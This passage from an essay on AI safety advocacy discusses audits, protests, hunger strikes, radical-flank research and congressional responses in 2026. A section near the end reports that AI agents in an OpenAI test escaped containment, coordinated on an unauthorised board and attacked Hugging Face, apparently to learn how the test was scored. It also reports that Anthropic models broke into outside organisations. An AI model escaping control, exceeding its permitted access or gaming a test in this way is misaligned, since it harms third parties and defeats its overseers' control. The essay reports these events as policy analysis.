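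Nobody has settled who should pay for this work either. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. It acknowledged that no standards yet existed for evaluators' access or reporting. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it is less detached from the industry than a nonprofit such as METR.

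### From company promises to legal duties

Supporters of company pressure can answer the objection about competition by arguing that a voluntary promise is worth winning even if competition would eventually erode it, because a legislature may make it law first. After Anthropic published its scaling policy in 2023, other leading companies wrote their own. The Seoul commitments turned the practice into a shared promise in 2024, and in 2025 California's SB 53 made publishing safety protocols a legal duty. By then, the largest developers could comply without changing much, which probably made the law easier to pass.

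The history supports that argument about disclosure but not about a pause. Lawmakers in California, New York and Illinois adopted the least demanding part of the companies' policies. None required a developer to stop if its safeguards were inadequate, and about five months after Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic gave up its pledge to do so. The process also took two years. Da Rui and Fournes warn that governments lose leverage as AI systems become part of public infrastructure, so a norm that develops slowly may reach legislators when it is harder to enforce.

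A promise can also acquire legal force without a new statute. In his case under the Unfair Competition Law, Bonta treats OpenAI's public assurances about safety as statements that a court can judge true or false. If he succeeds, companies will find it riskier to break their promises, so the promises that campaigners extract will constrain them more. Companies may then word their promises so carefully that nobody can sue over them.

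Outside evaluation has already influenced the debate about legislation. METR reported how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, an independent measurement of a kind that was not available a year earlier. Alex Bores, Nathan Calvin and others then called for new rules on AI systems that build their successors.

The terms the companies set now may also shape the law. When Illinois's compulsory audits begin in 2028, somebody will have to decide whether auditors may question any employee, read internal messages and publish findings the company dislikes. The 2026 contracts will be the obvious models. An audit that follows METR's arrangement at Anthropic could find problems the company missed, while one that follows Transluce's at OpenAI would mostly examine what the company chose to show.

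## Civil disobedience and its limits

Some activists expect lawsuits, audits and new laws to come too late, and a few have responded by breaking the law openly. The philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law, meant to change laws or government policy. He thought people who commit it should be willing to accept the legal consequences, because this shows that they still respect the law in general. An activist who locks a company's front door and waits for the police is practising civil disobedience. The definition excludes lawful marches, violence against people, and sabotage, such as smashing the company's windows at night and running away.

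Hunger strikes are usually legal, but they belong in a discussion of civil disobedience because, like blockades, they depend on the protester's willingness to suffer for the cause.

### The blockades of OpenAI

Stop AI says its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, blocked the road outside one OpenAI office in San Francisco on 12 September 2024, and the entrance to another on 24 September and 21 October. On 22 February 2025, members of the group chained OpenAI's front door shut and sat in front of it. Police told them they could keep protesting on a public pavement a few feet away, but they refused to move, according to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco*.

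One of them, a retired teacher named Wynd Kaufmyn, was the first member of Stop AI to stand trial in the city. Stop AI had expected its founders' trial to open in January 2025. KALW's *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (2025) reported from the courthouse that November, but no jury reached a verdict until June 2026.

Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reported that Kaufmyn's lawyer relied on the necessity defence. In California this can excuse a crime if the defendant reasonably believed there was an emergency, had no adequate legal alternative, and did not create a greater danger than the one she was trying to prevent. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, testified for her, but the jury convicted her of four misdemeanours. According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*,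 the judge dismissed one of them, interfering with a business, on free speech grounds. The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she expected to serve seven, and ordered her to stay 20 yards away from OpenAI's headquarters. She went to jail in August, almost eighteen months after the blockade.

The verdict doesn't show what the jurors thought about AI. A juror could have believed everything Russell said and still doubted that a chained door would prevent a catastrophe, or that Kaufmyn had run out of legal options. An acquittal would not have given other activists a right to blockade, because a jury's verdict does not bind other courts.

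David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, said that Kaufmyn could become "the Rosa Parks of AI risk", according to NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail Tells OpenAI, Anthropic And Meta*. The comparison is generous, because Parks made her demand clear by breaking the segregation rules she opposed, while Kaufmyn broke a trespassing law that she does not oppose. Most of the Black residents of Parks's city then boycotted the buses, whereas about 20 supporters came to hear Kaufmyn announce her sentence. Kaufmyn told them that Stop AI was turning its attention from the companies to the city's legislators, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies".

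The blockades continued anyway. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people demonstrated outside its San Francisco headquarters. Police handcuffed at least four of them, including Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors, according to Pho's *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (2026). About 30 people protested outside the Nasdaq stock exchange in New York, where police detained several, according to UA.News' *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO*. Some of the New York protesters were there mainly to oppose surveillance and immigration enforcement.

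### Hunger strikes

In early September 2025 Reichstadter stopped eating outside Anthropic's headquarters. He wanted Dario Amodei to meet him, acknowledge that AI threatens human existence and call for an end to its development. Two other activists, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office, where Waite (2025) interviewed them for *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’*. They asked for much less than Reichstadter did. They wanted DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, to say that his company would stop releasing frontier models if its competitors agreed to stop too. A company gives up very little by making that promise if nobody else makes it, and the promise offers the kind of reassurance that rivals in a trust dilemma need.

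Trazzi gave up after a week, when he had nearly fainted. Reichstadter got no response from Amodei, according to Gazetteer SF, and ended his strike after 30 days because, he said, his "body was beginning to shut down".

Elliot Callender, 22, started another hunger strike outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026. His main demand was that the company give up recursive self-improvement. Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, reported that he also wanted it to stop training AI and to spend at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. He listed eight conditions and promised to end the strike if any one of them was met, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). One condition was that Anthropic warn its users that AI might kill everyone. The company had already warned of catastrophic risk before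 selling its shares, so meeting this condition would mostly change who reads the warning. The strike was in its tenth day on 2 December, when Pho (2026) described it in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*.

"It would be bad press for Anthropic if I had to go 40+ days," Callender said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*. His plan works only if the public would blame the company for his suffering. One commenter in *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* expected only people who already agreed with the striker to notice, and feared that their attention would tempt others to harm themselves in the same way. Another replied that critics were too quick to call hunger strikes useless, given how little evidence there was either way. The 2025 strikes won no concessions. Their defenders can point only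 to publicity whose effects nobody has measured, which is a weak justification for a serious risk to someone's health.

### The argument from urgency

*The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement* describes how campaigns against a profitable technology tend to escalate. Researchers and campaigners raise the alarm, but very little happens because powerful companies benefit from the technology. Campaigners then hold demonstrations, and when those fail, some turn to sit-ins and blockades. An activist who expects superintelligence within two or three years cannot wait for each stage to fail. Reichstadter wrote that the days left to end the race "are dwindling rapidly", according to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*. The slow pace of legislation gives his view some support, since even Illinois's compulsory audits do not begin until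 2028.

But disobedience is not necessarily any faster. A locked door delays some employees for a few hours, while the company's training runs continue in data centres elsewhere. A blockade can therefore work only by changing what other people do, and the activists mostly want to influence politicians. Kaufmyn hopes to win over San Francisco's city supervisors, who have even less power over AI than a state legislature. Callender asked Californians to phone Governor Newsom and request a legislative session on recursive self-improvement. For these activists, disobedience is a riskier way of campaigning for government action, so it offers no fallback if governments refuse.

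Disobedience might still help lawful campaigns succeed sooner. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that advocates have to shift the Overton window, the range of policies people consider reasonable, until it includes a pause. Activists who blockade offices and demand a permanent ban might do this by making a pause look moderate.

### Whether radicals help moderates

A movement's radical wing can raise or lower support for its moderate wing. Social scientists call this the radical flank effect. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. All participants read the same description of a moderate group, but the tactics and aims of another group in the same movement varied. When the other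 group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, the moderate group seemed less radical by comparison, and participants then identified with it more and supported it more.

In the experiments, radical tactics produced this effect but radical aims did not. This counts against the idea that demanding a permanent ban makes a pause look moderate. The tactics tested were also harsher than Stop AI's, so a sit-in might have a weaker effect.

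*Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek et al., 2024) examines a real campaign. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for a week. The pollster YouGov surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from about 50 to 53 per cent, and increased awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with increased support for Friends of the Earth. The study had no comparison group that missed the protests, and a United Nations climate summit opened the same week, so it is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the experiments.

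A moderate group can gain supporters even as support for its cause falls. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reported six experiments in which participants gave less support to movements that blocked highways, vandalised property or used other extreme forms of protest. In five of the six, participants also became less favourable to the movement's central cause. This should worry PauseAI more than the other results encourage it, because it cares more about securing a treaty than about its own popularity.

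Nobody appears to have published a comparable experiment on AI protest, and the climate findings may not apply to it. Half of the British public already supported Friends of the Earth before the motorway protests, and most people had held an opinion about climate change for years. But many people have never heard of PauseAI, so they have no familiar moderate group to turn to when they dislike a blockade. Some will first hear of the risk of extinction from AI in a news story about a blockade. The experiments also gave participants clear descriptions of each group, whereas newspaper readers have to distinguish between PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI themselves.

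An unknown cause has more to gain from publicity than a well-known one, but Stop AI may be too small to get much. Its protests have mostly inconvenienced the staff of one or two companies, whereas Just Stop Oil held up thousands of drivers.

In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of the research group Social Change Lab, who worked on the Just Stop Oil study, named variety in tactics as a key lesson of the climate movement. Bill Moyer's scheme of four roles, which da Rui and Fournes use to explain PauseAI's work, also includes rebels. Yet Fournes called direct action such as gluing oneself to a road "extremely counterproductive" in a newspaper feature that Formosa Deportiva reposted as *Pull the plug*. The feature followed members of Pull the Plug, a group of about 300 founded in January 2026, as they interrupted a technology industry dinner. Fournes expected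 an "immune response" from the public and thought AI companies would use such protests to portray the whole movement as criminal. His view fits Moyer's scheme more easily if rebels help moderates by contrast, because PauseAI would then gain more by condemning the rebels than by joining them.

### Why nearly every group rejects violence

PauseAI forbids its members to break the law at protests, while Stop AI accepts some lawbreaking. Both reject violence. The ethical case against violence is that a private person has no right to injure someone for working on a dangerous technology, however sincerely he believes in the danger. He may also be wrong about the danger, and a company can reopen a blocked door much more easily than anyone can undo an injury.

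The advocates' own account of the race between AI companies suggests that violence would not reduce the danger. On that account, if one company decided to stop, its rivals would keep racing, and they would also keep racing if that company were attacked. Violence would also lose campaigners the trust of the politicians and voters they need for a treaty. Critics sometimes say that people who really expect extinction ought to regard violence as justified, but that would follow only if violence reduced the danger.

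Some critics accuse Yudkowsky of advocating violence because his 2023 article in TIME argued that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was describing how states might enforce an international agreement, much as they enforce other laws with police or soldiers. This differs from a private attack, even if it is far too dangerous.

The issue became urgent for campaigners in April 2026, when someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home. A 20-year-old man pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson, and also faces federal charges, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). According to court filings, he had written warnings of "impending extinction". His lawyer says the man was having a mental health crisis and had publicly supported peaceful measures. In July a judge set a date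 for a preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said the man had never been a member. PauseAI found 34 messages from him on its public chat server and said none explicitly called for violence. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Somebody answered with a firm yes, and he stopped posting several months before the attack.

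PauseAI's rule is to break publicly with anyone who advocates violence. This makes its position clear to outsiders and volunteers, but leaves it with little influence over the people it has driven away. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organising matters even more after the attack because it gives people "something other than violence to do". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher critical of both groups, thinks their talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young followers even if the groups never call for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, thinks it is wrong to blame such acts on the mere existence of campaign groups, and warns that ignoring the groups' concerns breeds resentment. One unresolved criminal case is too little evidence to decide between these views.

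Stop AI has had to apply its rule of nonviolence to one of its founders, Kirchner. Goldman reported that Kirchner allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, another leader of the group, during a dispute in which Kirchner reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to murder people at its offices. He then disappeared and was still missing in April 2026.

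A loosely organised group has a harder time showing that it has broken with someone. Stop AI says it also removed Reichstadter in 2025, but Gazetteer SF still described him as affiliated with the group in 2026. When police arrested him outside Anthropic that November, Stop AI's members were protesting at the same doors.

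## Preparing for a crisis that changes the politics

Some advocates accept that governments may do little for years, and prepare for the moment when governments suddenly want to act. They hope for a crisis window, a short period after a shocking event when policies that were politically impossible can pass. The window may close within weeks, so any policy advocates want passed has to be ready beforehand.

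### Three paths when interest is low

The international summit series that began in Britain in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit had become the AI Action Summit by the time it met in Paris in early 2025. There the US vice-president, JD Vance, said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." In a short guide in Transformer, Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recommended three paths for working while governments are uninterested.

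One strategy is to raise political interest in AI safety, either by informing politicians directly or by worrying the public enough that voters pressure them. ControlAI and PauseAI work this way. The strategy relies on important people caring more once they know more, which Whittlestone considers reasonable only up to a point.

Another path takes the level of interest as fixed and looks for measures that reduce AI risk while serving a goal politicians already have. Whittlestone insists that the other goal be real, and rejects passing off safety rules as something else. (Leicht had the same objection to renaming AI safety "AI security".) She gives three examples:

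- Defensive technology, such as using AI to develop vaccines. It would protect people against diseases that someone had engineered with AI, and it appeals to ministers who want economic growth.
- Monitoring capacity, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Officials who can test the newest models are better placed to spot dangers, but also useful applications and threats from abroad.
- Crisis preparedness. AI could make attacks on power or water systems more frequent and more severe, and a government has to deal with those whatever it thinks about extinction.

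On the last path, advocates prepare proposals for when interest returns. They might write a detailed blueprint for a law that has no chance of passing today, so that a minister who wants one after an accident does not have to start from nothing.

Most of the measures on the second path are hedges, because a vaccine or a testing institute is useful whether or not there is ever a treaty. A blueprint is useful only if a crisis makes it politically possible to adopt. The residents of the riverside street could fill sandbags, which help in any flood, or they could have an engineer draw up the wall so that the council can vote for it the week after a flood. The drawings will be very useful if the first flood is small.

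### The whirlwind and the accident that comes too late

PauseAI's version of the strategy depends more on people than on documents. Da Rui and Fournes take the idea of a "moment of the whirlwind" from Mark and Paul Engler, who used it in 2016 for a sudden surge of participation far beyond a movement's usual supporters. During the surge, things that seemed politically impossible briefly become achievable, but only for a movement that is already organised. PauseAI therefore wants trained organisers in many countries before anything happens. In principle its work fits well with Whittlestone's, since a crowd gives politicians a reason to pass a blueprint.

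Leicht doubted that the right kind of event would come. Many dangers do increasing amounts of harm, which builds political support for dealing with them. Natural disasters help environmental campaigners, and support for nuclear power fell sharply after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. He wrote that AI "could go well up until it goes really badly." There may be no warning accident, or the first serious one may destroy most of the institutions that were supposed to learn from it.

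His objection affects how much preparation is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a survivable warning has a 30% chance of coming early enough, and that years of preparation raise advocates' chance of turning it into the policy they want from 10% to 20%. The preparation then raises their overall chance of winning the policy this way by three percentage points. If Leicht is right and the chance of such a warning is lower, say 5%, the same work adds only half a point. Events in the second half of 2026 provide some evidence about both the chance of a warning and the chance of turning it into policy.

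### From the July attack to the September alarm

In mid-July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their controlled environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, and in September it disclosed a fourth case.

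These incidents answer part of Leicht's objection. AI systems did something their developers had tried to prevent, people found out, and nobody died. A warning can come before a catastrophe, so w was not negligible.

Yet Congress showed little urgency for almost two months. That changed in the second week of September, after Jacob Coxon's public warning and Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* attributed lawmakers' new urgency to the industry's warnings, and noted that most of them were leaving Washington that week until after the November elections. The attack alone did not create this limited opportunity. People with inside knowledge did more to create it by telling the public what such systems might do next. That is encouraging for campaigners, who can influence how people understand an accident even though they cannot decide when one happens.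 But they had only a few days to use the alarm while Congress was still sitting.

Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, demanded "decisive congressional action immediately". Some of his colleagues asked the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to postpone the recess until lawmakers passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Johnson replied that companies that wanted to slow down could do so without the government, and that a moratorium would end America's lead over China. President Trump blamed the warnings on "a lot of negative forces", as Basu reported in *Washington's AI paralysis* (2026), and a day later he called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy".

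In his reply, Johnson did not address the competition between companies, which was why Amodei had asked for coordination. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, also told the companies to slow themselves down, and saw no need for Washington to impose the same pace on their competitors. Other Trump allies suspected the largest companies of using the alarm to get rules that suited them.

Senators had several bills to choose from. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted companies to keep control of a "kill switch" for their AI systems. The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a plan to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the window for acting before the elections was "essentially shut". Kennedy told them that passing an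 AI bill would be impossible before the vote, and probably also in the weeks between the vote and the new Congress in January. Basu thought agreement was unlikely before Trump's term ends in early 2029.

The bill closest to what pause campaigners want appeared a week later. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented it on 23 September, the day the heads of AI companies urged the United Nations to act. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a government department to enforce the ban. Companies would also have to pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public, and offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years.

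The bill defines superintelligence partly by what a system can do. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists criteria including the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without permission, and keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. OpenAI's agents had already gotten into secured systems without permission in July, and METR later found that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. A definition that existing systems partly meet would make the ban harder to evade, but opponents could fairly say that it covers much more than what people usually mean by superintelligence.

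### What governments adopted

Trump acted within two weeks of dismissing the warnings, though not through legislation. On 25 September the White House announced the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and the channel for reporting incidents. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and the Chinese government's statement, which ChinaTechNews quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls the arrangement a dialogue on AI. So the two countries had not agreed to discuss superintelligence in the advocates' sense, though they still could.

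Four days later Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. The companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and to keep them from breaking into other systems, as happened in July. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The Accord is voluntary. The government does not appoint the auditors or tell them what to test, and the companies are to work out standards among themselves.

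On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. This could become a nuisance for campaigners, because a voter who hears that someone wants to ban superintelligence may now think of ChatGPT.

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force. The force was to consult public interest groups as well as AI companies, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported on 26 October that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had drawn up a framework that would show the government how much AI contributes to making new models.

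Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, after campaigners had asked them to negotiate a treaty there. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks mentioned this. At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. An unwritten promise about weapons has some value between two nuclear powers, but it doesn't affect how fast companies develop AI.

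Proposals continued after the elections, which gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January. On 30 November Amodei published an outline for legislation, which Common Dreams summarised in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Companies would have to assess risks before training an advanced model, and the government could block models that failed independent tests. Amodei also suggested that a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. He still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable". Casar answered that slowing down was not enough and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

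In early December, Sanders called AI a national emergency and said he would reintroduce his bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Lawmakers still did not clearly agree on what a law should contain, WPXI reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*.

### What advocates had ready

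When the alarm came in September, advocates and sympathetic lawmakers had already written several proposals. MIRI had published a full draft treaty, ControlAI had American bills, and the AI Futures Project had released its plan for a slowdown in July. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act was before the House. The table compares binding proposals from 2025 and 2026 with what the US government had done by early December.

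| Aim | Binding proposal | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | FRONTIER Act | Accepted a voluntary promise from six companies |
| Reports of serious incidents | FRONTIER Act | Agreed a warning channel with China, with no general federal duty on developers |
| Power to stop a dangerous system | FRONTIER Act, AI Kill Switch Act | Nothing |
| A ban on superintelligence | Sanders and Casar's bill | Nothing |
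| An international halt | MIRI's draft treaty | Began a dialogue with China |
| Plans for an AI emergency | None needed | Told Clayton's force to write them |

The audits are the clearest example of a voluntary measure taking the place of a binding one. Moderate advocates such as Arnold and Toner had recommended independent auditors for years, and Illinois had just made them compulsory from 2028. The Accord adopted the idea without the legal duty. OpenAI's treatment of Altman's pledge to outside evaluators suggests that a weak promise can make a stronger one easier to forget. Yet earlier voluntary promises to publish safety plans led to state laws, and WPXI noted that the Accord left room for later regulation. After only a few months, it is too early to tell whether the voluntary audits will lead to a legal requirement or take the place of one.

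One provision of the FRONTIER Act would be particularly useful in a crisis because, according to Crowell & Moring, it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu plans to promote, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. If either bill became law, the slowest step, getting legislation through Congress, would be finished before the emergency. In that respect it would be better preparation than a plan that had not been enacted, although an official would still have to be willing to use the power. In November, Vance said "We don't see a crisis coming down", according to Newsweek's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*.

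PauseAI was less ready than the people who had written bills, and it was short of money when public interest was high. The marches and rallies of that autumn were nothing like the surge the Englers describe. If a whirlwind requires large crowds of newcomers, no whirlwind had occurred by December.

### Why Congress passed nothing

A member of Johnson's own party had already co-written a bill, the FRONTIER Act, when Johnson said he would call the House back for a vote on AI regulation "if we had the solution". His explanation suggests that advocates had not prepared enough, but WYSO reports that leaders of both parties had shown little interest in the bill.

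Basu found that Democrats shared a sense of urgency but had no common position on what to do, and their proposals ranged from a new committee to a ban with prison sentences. Some of the work also came late. Sanders and Casar presented their bill a week after senators had given up on acting before the elections, and Amodei's outline came eleven weeks after his first essay. The complaint about preparation therefore has some merit, if preparation includes persuading allies to agree on one bill in advance. Whittlestone's blueprints alone would not have produced that agreement.

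Lack of power explains more. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump opposed binding rules and Johnson mostly deferred to the White House. Every new federal measure in the table was one that Trump could take without Congress. Even the Senate majority leader had not turned his modest plan for testing and reporting into law. A perfectly drafted bill would have met the same obstacle. Sanders hopes Trump will change his position, telling McQue (2026) in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* that Trump "changes his mind every day", but Trump's remarks in Shenzhen gave little sign of a change.

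Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress throughout the autumn, so divided government, which begins only in January 2027, is not the explanation. Divided governments have also acted quickly before. George W. Bush's administration worked with a Democratic Congress to rescue the banks in 2008, and Trump's first administration agreed on economic relief with a Democratic House during the pandemic in 2020. The coming elections still mattered, because Democrats expected to gain power and, according to WYSO, appeared ready to wait for it.

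The attack on Hugging Face may also have been too mild to change the politics. In 2008 people could see their savings at risk, and in 2020 they could see hospitals filling up. Few voters would have noticed the July attack if the news had not covered it. Senator Mark Warner, a former technology executive, said Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment". Still, harm alone does not determine whether an accident changes politics. Leicht's own example, Three Mile Island, killed nobody, but more than 100,000 people left their homes and everyone knew where the plant was. A software intrusion does not give the residents of a particular area the same reason to be afraid.

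#### A second shock in the same autumn

A scandal at Nvidia that began in late October is a useful comparison. The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered a woman close to Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer already accused of helping restricted chips reach China. Within four weeks, according to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department had issued a rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips through data centres abroad and had added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist. They add that Johnson and Jeffries both supported putting chip restrictions into the annual defence bill, and that lawmakers could take them from several existing drafts.

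This shock did no more visible damage to the public than the attack on Hugging Face, and the same president and Congress responded to it. That counts against the idea that the July incidents led to no binding rules simply because they were mild. The more obvious difference is that chip restrictions served an aim both parties and the administration already had, staying ahead of China. Prepared text helped people who already wanted to act. The comparison is loose, because export restrictions mostly affect foreign buyers and are familiar work for the Commerce Department, whereas a limit on training would hit America's most valuable companies.

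For advocates, this is an argument for Whittlestone's second path. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin lists measures that might win large majorities in both parties, including protecting AI models from theft, tightening chip controls, and perhaps requiring incident reports and kill switches. He thinks chip controls would also give America more bargaining power if it ever wanted a treaty. But the controls could equally convince American leaders that they can win the race. None of the measures would make a developer train a smaller model.

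Even together, the two shocks don't show whether the obstacle was a lack of power or a lack of severity. A worse accident would have made it politically harder to oppose rules, so Trump might have given way, but no one can say how much worse it would have had to be. Learning more would take another accident under Trump, or a similar one under a different president. The window may also still be open. In the AP-NORC poll WPXI cites, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants compulsory audits, told WPXI that she was more hopeful about federal rules than a year earlier. In w × q, the events of 2026 are a reason to raise w, and a weaker reason to lower q while Trump is president.

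### Preparing for the damage itself

Crisis preparedness can also be a fallback plan. If no binding rule comes in time, a society that detects attacks early, keeps essential services running and knows who is in charge will suffer less. Much of this preparation needs no law. A hospital can practise working for a day without computers, and a bank can keep copies of its records where an intruder cannot reach them.

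Clayton's duties include "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. He had an early test in November, when a series of outages disrupted email, air travel and banking. He concluded, Newsweek reported, that they were neither a cyberattack nor a coordinated operation by a foreign state. Newsweek also cited Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official, who warned that mostly harmless outages like these could one day become a much bigger disaster. In the House, the new caucus on AI safety intends to act as a rapid-response body. When an AI system malfunctions, its members would ask contacts in industry and intelligence why, then advise Congress. That might shorten the delay between an event and a proposal. Advocates lost most of the summer to that delay in 2026.

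How much preparedness adds to the chance of survival without a policy (f in the earlier formula) depends on the danger. Preparedness could greatly reduce deaths from an engineered disease or an attack on the power supply, but it would do little against a superintelligence that had planned for the response. Someone with MIRI's outlook would therefore value it mainly for the warning it might give.

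In the July attack, an emergency plan that relied on the developer for that warning would have started too late. OpenAI says it worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack had ended and four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

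## What other movements did when legislation stalled

AI safety advocates came out of the alarm of 2026 without a federal law. Earlier campaigners on climate change, farm animals, nuclear arsenals and nuclear tests also wanted a law or treaty that stalled. In each case, it matters why the law or treaty stalled, whether the campaigners had an alternative ready or had to improvise one, and what the alternative achieved.

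### Climate campaigners after 2010

In 2009 the largest American environmental groups wanted Congress to cap the country's carbon emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. Several of them had spent two years working out the details with large corporations in a coalition called the US Climate Action Partnership. Prospects looked good, since both 2008 presidential candidates had backed some form of cap and trade. The House passed a bill by 219 votes to 212 that June. But in July 2010 the Senate's Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up on passing one because no version could get the 60 votes it needed.

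The political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013), in *Naming the Problem*, blamed the coalition's reliance on insiders. Its leaders assumed Congress would pass a plan that environmentalists and executives agreed on. They counted on the businesses to bring in Republican votes, according to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation*. But by then Republican politicians had more to fear from conservative activists than from business leaders. When Tea Party protesters turned up at local meetings in the summer of 2009, the coalition had no comparable network of supporters to send. Skocpol thinks it wasted most of the millions it spent on advertising.

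Many environmentalists preferred to blame the recession for the climate bill's failure. Legal Planet's *Theda Skocpol on Federal Carbon Policy Design* (2013) gives this some support, citing research that Google searches for "global warming" fell in states where unemployment was rising. But the recession did not make every big reform impossible, since the same Congress passed a large health reform during it. Skocpol gives much of the credit to a national network of health campaigners, who kept working toward the same goal after their bill nearly died in January 2010, while climate groups quarrelled over what to support. Better organising might still not have saved the climate bill, because a carbon cap threatened important industries in several Democratic senators' states.

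The climate movement also had a possible crisis window. In April 2010, while the bill was failing, BP's Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Some campaigners later said they had missed their chance. Skocpol thought it implausible that anyone could have organised widespread protests that spring without months of preparation. PauseAI trains organisers early for the same reason. The disaster worsened the split between environmental groups.

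In December 2009 Senators Maria Cantwell and Susan Collins proposed an alternative bill that would sell all the permits and return most of the money to the public, about $1,100 a year for a family of four. It was 39 pages long, compared with more than a thousand for the main bill. Skocpol saw the idea as a promising basis for a future popular campaign, but not a realistic option in 2010, because the bill came late and had no movement behind it. Advocates who write model AI laws for use in a crisis could face the same problem.

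#### What replaced the bill

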